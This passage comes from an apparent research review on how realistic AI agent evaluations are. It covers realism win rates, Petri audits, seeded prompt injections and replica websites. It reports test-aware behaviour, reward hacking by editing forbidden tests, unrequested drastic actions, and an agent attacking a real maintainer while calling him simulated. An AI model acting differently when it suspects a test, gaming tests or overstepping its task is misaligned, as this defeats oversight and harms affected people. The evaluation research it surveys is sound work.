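WARP's no-rewrite baseline, which leaves the tasks as they were, could separate the effect of rewriting from the other causes of the gap. The abstract reports that rewriting lowered awareness relative to this baseline, but it doesn't give the baseline's attack success rate. Rewriting would account for about 6 points of the gap if that rate were 75%, and about 51 points if it were 30%.

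The notice about evaluation had an effect of 10.9 points, about a fifth of the 58.4-point gap with DoomArena. Removing suspicion might have a larger effect than adding more of it, but even if removing all suspicion doubled DoomArena's rate, the result would be 44.6%, still 36 points below WARP's. Stronger attacks therefore seem likely to explain much of the gap, though this is an inference.

Benchmarks may also define success differently. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the tool the attacker wanted counted as success, but 1.2% when success depended on what the agent did with the tool.

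### The realism win rate

Testers can measure realism separately from behaviour by comparing whole transcripts. A judge, usually a language model, sees one transcript from a test and one from real use, and tries to pick the real one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge wrongly picks the test. A rate of 0% means the judge always spots the test, and guessing would give 50%.

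Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, prefer this to asking their judge for a score out of ten, because the judge confidently scored some real coding sessions as tests and its scores clustered around a few values.

The order in which the judge sees the transcripts can distort the win rate. Suppose a tester compares one transcript of Joan's cancellation with ten from a real shop, and shows each pair in both orders:

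| Position of the test transcript | Times the judge thinks it is real | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| first | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| second | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| both orders combined | 6 of 20 | 30% |

A tester who always puts the test second would report that the judge can't tell the difference, while one who always puts it first would report that the judge nearly always can. Combining the orders gives 30%, but this average doesn't show how often the verdict changes with position. If the one pair that the test wins in first position is also among its five wins in second position, the judge gives the same answer in both orders for only six pairs and changes its answer for the other four.

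A judge that always picks the second transcript as real would give a balanced win rate of 50%, however bad the replica was. So the tester should also report how often swapping the order of the transcripts changes the verdict.

### Real prompts, tools and code

Kissane and colleagues used the win rate to study Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool. In a Petri audit, an auditor model plays the user and makes up every tool's replies, while a target model tries to do the task. The auditor normally invents the whole environment, which tends to leave clues that it isn't real. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), real tool definitions and real code to draw on.

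In each of five scenarios, the target had to fix a program to pass an impossible test, and the user had told it not to change the tests. Changing them anyway counted as reward hacking, which means cheating to make a task look finished. Over 50 audits, the real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less often. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the margin of error was large.

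This is some evidence that realism can improve a good deal without changing behaviour, though it doesn't rule out an effect in other conditions. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test, and at a win rate of 32.8% the model still has plenty of clues.

Real materials also can't make every task plausible. In another scenario, the target received alerts that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent this. The win rate stayed near 0% with the real materials alone. Writing the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials as well raised it only to 19.3%.

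Souly and colleagues separated the task from the environment differently, by having models redo coding tasks in a simulated environment that their own staff had originally given to Claude Code. Models asked to tell the original runs from the simulated ones did little better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the same models could still pick out tasks in the simulated environment that offered a chance to sabotage research. For the kitchen shop, this suggests realistic surroundings could help with an everyday errand like Joan's, but would help less with a task that offers the agent every customer's card number.

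### Why the measure is fragile

Menon tested whether the judge's choice depends on the order of the transcripts, using ten Petri transcripts and ten real conversations. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, it chose the Petri transcripts 30 to 43 percentage points more often when they came second. With Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

Menon also had the judges score each transcript separately. No test transcript scored higher than any real one, so based on these scores, test transcripts would win 0% of pairwise comparisons. But when the judges compared pairs in both orders, the test transcripts won 28% to 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and 4.4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. A judge may recognize a test when it sees one transcript but become less certain when it sees two. An agent at work sees only its own session, which is a reason to take the separate scores seriously. Menon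 leaves open which method is closer to the awareness that matters.

The sample is small and both judges come from Anthropic, but Sonnet 4.5 was also the main judge in Kissane and colleagues' study. A bias that affected all their audits equally wouldn't produce a rise from 4.6% to 32.8%, so the improvement is more believable than the final number. It would be wrong to read 32.8% as about two thirds of the way to a perfect replica.

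If all the real sessions are harmless, a judge can tell the test sessions from the real ones by looking for bad behaviour. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) avoids this by including misbehaviour in ten of its 30 real sessions. Someone testing a shop's agent would similarly need some real sessions in which an agent cancelled the wrong order.

### Petri 2.0 filters out implausible messages

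Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's moves before the target sees it and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also rewrote many of the scenarios. On Claude models, the classifier alone lowered stated awareness of being tested by a median of 37.2%, the new scenarios alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so with both changes, a model that used to mention a test in 20 audits out of 100 would still mention it in 10 or 11.

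The results cover only what models said. Anthropic expects unstated awareness to fall too, but has no concrete evidence of how much.

Most of the ten models Anthropic tested misbehaved about as often as before. Several showed less unprompted initiative, meaning they took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Anthropic read the transcripts and found a likely explanation other than better behaviour. The more realistic scenarios put the opportunity to misbehave later and surrounded it with ordinary material, so some models never noticed it.

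A seeded shop can have the same problem. If the tester moves the hidden instruction from the first review of the kettle to the ninetieth, an agent that reads only the first ten will never see it. The tester therefore needs to log whether the agent reached the instruction, and report refusals separately from runs in which the agent never saw it. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* found that a defect in one test setup removed 91% of attacks before the agent saw them, but the setup still counted each as a trial.

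### Spending more computation on each message

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, make the auditor revise everything it sends. For each message or tool reply, their main method works as follows:

1. The auditor drafts four versions.
2. A copy of the target model criticizes each version, and the auditor revises it. The copy then chooses whichever of the old and new versions looks more like real use. Each of the four versions goes through this step twice.
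3. The four survivors compete in pairs, with the copy again choosing between them.
4. The target sees only the winner.

By this count, one message takes four drafts, eight criticisms, eight revisions and 11 comparisons. That makes 31 model calls per message, compared with one in an ordinary audit. The table gives the win rates and the direction in which concerning behaviour changed. For the win rates, each target model judged transcripts of its own audits.

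| Target model | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, revised audit | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |

The last column doesn't isolate the effect of realism on behaviour, because the revisions also changed what the models were asked to do. Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse when an ordinary audit made the harm explicit, and to go along when a revised audit placed the harm inside routine work. GPT-5.5's worst behaviour in ordinary audits was drastic action that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the revised audits no longer created the circumstances that provoked it. These changes could occur even if neither model ever suspected it was being tested.

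Some audits also drifted away from their purpose. The GPT-5.5 audits' score for how closely they followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, when Ahlqvist and colleagues looked only at audits that had kept to their purpose, the gains in realism remained.

The second technique runs the target inside a real coding program, such as Claude Code, with the program's own instructions and tools. This raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but the four other models tested reached only 2% or 3%. Stated awareness stayed roughly the same.

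Newer models also seem harder to fool than those in Souly and colleagues' study. Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 real coding tasks and compared each with its original. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither technique reached a win rate of 20%. The two comparisons differ in their details, but simulated environments that fooled models from 2025 may not fool later ones.

### No experiment isolates the seeded records

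None of these experiments changes only the records in a database. *WARP* added a notice in one experiment and changed tasks and attacks together in another. Kissane and colleagues changed prompts, tools and code. Anthropic and Ahlqvist's team changed the auditor's messages and tool replies. The clues Google noticed in Mirror Dimension were web addresses and unfinished pages.

Kissane and colleagues come closest, because some of their audits used only the real prompts and tools, while others added real code. A coding agent reads and changes code, much as Joan's agent reads and changes orders. The real materials also made the judge much less likely to give "too clean" as its reason for identifying a test, which suggests that untidy contents can make a test harder to recognize. But that analysis didn't separate the code from the other real materials, so the code may not explain the whole effect.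 The targets also didn't cheat at a significantly different rate.

*AgentCanary* (2026) varies contents differently, planting malicious instructions either among information relevant to the task or without that information. In the second case, the agent lacks what it needs for its ordinary task, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the contents from the effect of having nothing useful to do. It also doesn't compare realistic records with unrealistic ones.

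No published experiment appears to keep the pages, prompts, tools, addresses and attacks the same and change only the realism of the seeded records. The kitchen shop would be a good place to do one. The tester could make two databases, each with 645 rows:

- In the plain version, customers have names like Dunn2 and Dunn3, everybody has placed exactly five orders, and all the reviews are equally polite.
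- In the realistic version, the names are varied, a few customers have placed most of the orders, and some reviews contain complaints and spelling mistakes.

Joan's orders, including the near misses, would be identical in both environments, because changing them would alter the difficulty of her task. The hidden instruction would also have the same wording and position. The tester would then compare how often agents obey it, how often they mention a test, and how often they cancel the right order.

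If agents obeyed the instruction 20% of the time in the plain shop and 30% of the time in the realistic one, a tester would need about 290 runs with each database to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That assumes the runs are independent, so the tester should spread them over many tasks instead of repeating Joan's task 580 times.

### When realism doesn't help

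An agent can act the same way whether or not it believes the people it affects are real. In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests, Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test, while stating that the person was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the incident with simulated tools, changing only the summary of earlier work given to the model. As they added evidence that the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But even with 16 such additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

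More realistic tests may also reveal less misbehaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Gram, a framework for testing Google's Gemini agents, in which realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave together brought measured sabotage close to zero. The separate effects of the two changes are unclear, but the result suggests that a higher rate of bad behaviour isn't proof of realism.

Kissane and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 harmful requests from real users, and the models said they might be in a test about 1% of the time. A replica that reproduced real use exactly would provoke suspicion at the same rate, so a suspicion rate of zero isn't necessarily the right target.

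Making audits more realistic also takes computation. Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount on longer ordinary audits, which ran for 235 turns instead of 30 and tried several approaches. These audits were less realistic, but the worst behaviour they found was more concerning. A tester who mainly wants to find failures may get more from extra attempts than from added realism. Realism is more useful when the tester has reason to think the model behaves well only because it recognizes tests.

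Realistic materials can also make the work harder to share. Ahlqvist and colleagues released the public conversations they used for comparison but not the coding sessions, which donors had provided for internal use only. A shop that supplied real customer sessions would probably impose stricter terms.

Greater realism makes a mistake in the test more dangerous, because an agent that can't tell the replica from the real service can't notice when it has left the replica. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that some models in real use say they are in a simulation. They recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that its surroundings are simulated. If Joan's agent changes her address and says she isn't real, the tester should still treat the change as misbehaviour.

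## Do results in seeded replicas carry over to live sites?

An agent that cancels the right order in the seeded kitchen shop may still fail in a real one. Researchers who call a replica valid may be making any of three claims:

- **Responses:** the replica responds as the real service does. If Joan's agent tries to cancel a shipped order, both shops refuse.
- **Training:** an agent trained in replicas gets better at using live sites.
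- **Ranking:** agents finish in the same order on the replica and the live site.

Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. A replica that copies every response exactly still can't rank agents if its tasks are so easy that every agent passes. Training can help even when the environment resembles no real service, as it did with Agent World Model's generated databases.

### Matching the real service's responses

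Pysklo and colleagues state precisely what their replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar have to match. They treat an API as a function f that takes a request r and a state S, and returns a new state S′ and an output O:

f(r, S) = (S′, O)

The replica is a second function, f̂. If R* is the set of requests that the benchmark's tasks use, the replica must satisfy:

f̂(r, S) = f(r, S) for every r in R* and every state S

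Limiting the requirement to R* makes it achievable. The 224 tasks use 108 API operations, from 19 in Linear to 37 in Google Calendar, and the replicas can leave out the rest. A replica's code can also differ from the original's, because the agent sees only the output. Pysklo and colleagues built the replicas from public documentation and software development kits, then ran automated conformance tests against the production APIs and probed unusual cases.

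A conformance test sends the same request to both systems, starting from the same state, and compares the results. For the kitchen shop, it might find this:

| Request | State before | Live shop | Replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| cancel order 187 | pending, 12 kettles in stock | cancelled, 13 in stock | cancelled, 13 in stock |
| cancel order 187 again | cancelled, 13 in stock | error | success, 14 in stock |
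| cancel order 194 | shipped | error | cancelled |

The replica responds correctly to the right action but not to either of the two mistakes. An agent that first tried to cancel the shipped kettle would get an error in the live shop and could look again, but in the replica it would cancel the wrong order and fail. The formula covers every state, but a test can only sample some, so the sample should include the near misses. As in a state diff, the comparison has to ignore fields such as timestamps.

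A replica's error messages and redirects can affect an agent's score. In one Linear run, an agent requested `issueStates`, which doesn't exist. The error message included `workflowStates` as a suggestion, and the agent corrected its request. In a Box run, the replica returned a redirect for a download request, as Box does. The agent's command didn't follow the redirect, so the agent received an empty file and failed the task. A simpler replica that returned the file directly would have made this agent look more capable.

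Agents also send requests that a task's author didn't expect. One Box task is to create a "hub", a shared space for organizing files. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried Box's older collections feature instead and wrongly reported success. A tester should log unexpected requests and check that the replica answers them realistically. Replicas can also become outdated. Box introduced the API for hubs in July 2025, so a replica finished that June would lack it.

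### What linked accounts add

Even an exact copy of one service leaves out its interactions with other services. *From the Wild Web to the Zoo* (ICLR 2026) describes Zoo, a simulated web that puts email, identity management, online shops, collaborative tools and web analytics in one network. Testers can read the applications' stored state and reset them to the same starting point.

*MUZZLE* (2026), which tests web agents with prompt injection, explains that Zoo's applications run in separate containers but can communicate and share state, while WebArena's applications don't interact. Some WebArena tasks do involve several sites, such as saving links from the forum in a file on the code-hosting site, but the agent has to carry the information from one site to the other.

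Suppose the kitchen shop emails Joan a code that she must enter to cancel an order. Her agent now needs access to her mailbox, which may also contain password-reset links for her other accounts. If the agent can't log in to the shop, it might reset her password without asking. It could then cancel the right kettle order, but Joan's old password would no longer work. A test that includes only the shop, with Joan already logged in, would not give the agent a chance to reset her password this way.

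Links also let an attack start in one service and cause harm in another. A message beside the cancellation code could tell the agent to change Joan's delivery address. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) uses Zoo's forum and webmail to first reach agents because outsiders can put unchecked content in both. It adds four sites controlled by attackers and two that deliver fake messages. The tester has to compare the state of every connected application to detect the harm, because the mailbox might look normal while the delivery address in the shop has changed.

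*Back to Basics* also connects its replicas to each other, and these connections can be inaccurate too. If the replica delivers Joan's code instantly but the real shop takes two minutes, an agent that gives up after 30 seconds will pass only in the replica.

### Training in replicas, testing on live sites

*WebHarbor* tests whether replicas can replace live sites for training. The researchers started with OpenWebRL-4B-SFT, an agent that had already learned from examples and, at 4 billion parameters, is small for a current model. They then trained it on 2,288 tasks across 123 replicas using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. They left out all 15 WebVoyager sites, 15 other sites and a fifth of the tasks on each of the 123 replicas.

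The main comparison is with OpenWebRL-4B, which started from the same version and was trained with the same method, but on 2,102 tasks on 704 live websites. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Test | Scored by | Starting version | Trained on live sites | Trained on replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live) | language model | 60.2 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web (live) | language model | 47.0 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
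| WebArena, already logged in | program | 26.1 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| WebArena, agent must log in | program | 21.2 | 16.8 | 26.1 |
| WebHarbor's own test set | program | 29.1 | 19.7 | 30.0 |

The replica-trained agent gained 21.0 points on live WebVoyager, although it had not trained on replicas of any of the sites. Online-Mind2Web is a weaker test of transfer to new sites because many of its sites had replicas in the training set, though its tasks were new to the agent. The agent also outscored the other open models in *WebHarbor*'s comparison. Apart from those in the table, the closest on WebVoyager was MolmoWeb-8B, which scored 78.2 on that benchmark and 35.3 on Online-Mind2Web.

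The size of the live gains is less certain. The live scores for the two comparison versions come from the OpenWebRL team's earlier report, and each score excludes runs that were invalid, for example because of a CAPTCHA, so the scores may cover somewhat different tasks. On the Online-Mind2Web information-retrieval tasks that ran validly for all three agents, the gain over the starting version was 15.1 points, compared with 23.4 in the table.

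More puzzlingly, training on replicas raised the score on the replicas' own test set by only 0.9 points, or about three tasks out of 306. One possible reason is the reward, which GPT-4.1 assigned after reading the agent's actions and final answer and viewing three screenshots. GPT-4.1 also judges WebVoyager, so the agent may have learned partly to produce answers that this judge accepts. Both trained agents improved greatly on the tests scored by a language model, but gained little or got worse on those scored by a program. The program-scored tests also involve more logins and changes to stored data, so the judge may not be the cause. Having people grade a sample of the live runs could help check this.

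The experiment doesn't show that replicas are better for training than live sites in general. The two training sets had different tasks, and only the replicas had many that required logging in or changing data. The replica-trained agent's largest advantages over the live-trained one were on these kinds of tasks, including 21.4 points on WebArena's transactions. The researchers also trained only one model. They didn't train another on less carefully built replicas, so the experiment doesn't show how much their months of human review helped.

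### Does the quality of the training sites matter?

Zhang and colleagues, who used validated writes in their 500 generated websites, tested the quality of the environment more directly by training the same small model on raw and repaired versions of generated sites. A search program could find a way to complete only 48.6% of the tasks on the raw sites, compared with 94.8% after repairs.

They then tested the trained models on three outside benchmarks, all of them simulated. MiniWoB++, the simplest, consists of short browser exercises.

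| Training | WebArena, 180 tasks | WebShop, 500 tasks | MiniWoB++, 560 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired sites, reward only for finishing | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired sites, reward for progress too | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The full method beat training on raw sites by 6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 points, but part of that gain comes from the additional reward for progress. The published comparison doesn't specify the reward used for the model trained on raw sites. If that model was also rewarded only for finishing, the difference between the first two rows would be due to the repairs, which would account for 2.3, 7.6 and 9.6 points. The 2.3-point gain on WebArena could be due to chance, since each of those two scores has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

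Removing parts of the method one at a time gave similar results. The full method had a 58.7% success rate on unseen synthetic sites. This fell to 48.8% without the check for contradictions between pages, 44.9% without the check on page content, and 42.6% without the reward for progress. The reward, whose removal left the sites unchanged, therefore mattered at least as much as either check.

Zhang and colleagues also put individual defects back into repaired sites and retrained the model. Defects that made a task impossible, such as a missing submit button, did the most harm, even though content errors were more common. In the kitchen shop, a broken Cancel button would probably damage training more than placeholder text in a product description, because an agent that finds the right order but can't cancel it gets no reward for finishing.

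These experiments concern whether a site works, and none of the sites copies a particular real one. They therefore support repairing broken training sites, but they don't show that closer copies of real sites train better agents.

### Do agents rank in the same order?

Few studies run the same agents on both replicas and live sites. *WAREX* (2025) tested three agents on WebArena, REAL's replicas and WebVoyager's live sites, but each benchmark had its own tasks. If an agent did better on REAL than on WebVoyager, the cause could be the tasks, the sites or the scoring.

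*WebHarbor* comes closer by comparing four agents on live WebVoyager and on replicas of the same 15 sites:

| Agent | Live sites | Replicas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1 | 78.5 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4 | 76.4 | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9 | 74.7 | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6 | 62.8 | +10.2 |

The four agents rank in the same order in both columns. This is encouraging, but four agents can finish in only 24 orders, so a random order would match about 4% of the time. The top three are also much closer on the replicas. Orchard-4B leads GPT-5.1 by 18.2 points on live sites but by 3.8 on the replicas, where Qwen3-VL-235B leads GPT-5.1 by 1.7. If each replica score covered about 643 tasks, the standard error of that 1.7-point difference would be roughly 2.4 points, so another run could easily reverse the order of Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-5.1.

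*WebHarbor* attributes the higher replica scores to the absence of outdated tasks and blocked pages. If that were the full explanation, these problems would have to lower GPT-5.1's score on live sites by about four times as many points as Orchard-4B's. Bot detection might affect agents differently, but the replicas could also be easier in ways that help some agents more than others.

In the earlier training results, OpenWebRL-4B scores 13.9 points higher than its starting version on live WebVoyager but 9.4 points lower on WebHarbor's test set. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that results on the replicas are wrong for either agent, but it does mean that a tester can't assume a ranking from one set of tasks will hold for another.

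### A comparison that could test the ranking

A better study would give the same agents the same tasks on the replica and the live site. For Joan's request, the owner of a live shop could create a test account with the replica's six orders and tell the warehouse not to send them. For Slack, the tester could fill a real workspace with the replica's messages. On sites the tester doesn't control, the comparison would mostly be limited to tasks that change nothing, such as finding a kettle's price. The replica would need to show the same price as the live site that day.

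A comparison of the same agent on a replica and the live site has to run the model through the same program on both, because changing the program could change how models rank. On WebHarbor's test set, GPT-5.5 passed 26.9% of tasks through the graphical interface and GPT-4.1 passed 26.4%. Through the coding program OpenCode, GPT-5.5 passed 79.7% and GPT-4.1 passed 1.0%.

Each agent should attempt every task several times on both the replica and the live site, with the runs mixed over the same days. If a live site blocks one agent, the tester should drop that task from the main comparison for every agent and report the block separately, because anyone choosing an agent for real use needs to know how often sites block it.

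The tester can then calculate Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. The result is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Swapping two adjacent agents gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 in a group of four and about 0.99 in a group of ten. A larger group is therefore more informative, especially if it includes agents of similar ability, since almost any test can separate a very weak agent from a very strong one.

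The live ranking will also vary by chance. The tester can estimate this by splitting the live runs in half and correlating the rankings from each half. If the two rankings correlate at only 0.9, a correlation of 0.88 between replica and live site is about as high as anyone could expect.

Even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't predict how often Joan's agent will succeed in the real shop. In *WebHarbor*'s comparison, scores were 4.4 to 18.8 points higher on the replicas than on the live sites, so subtracting one fixed amount from every replica score wouldn't give the live results.
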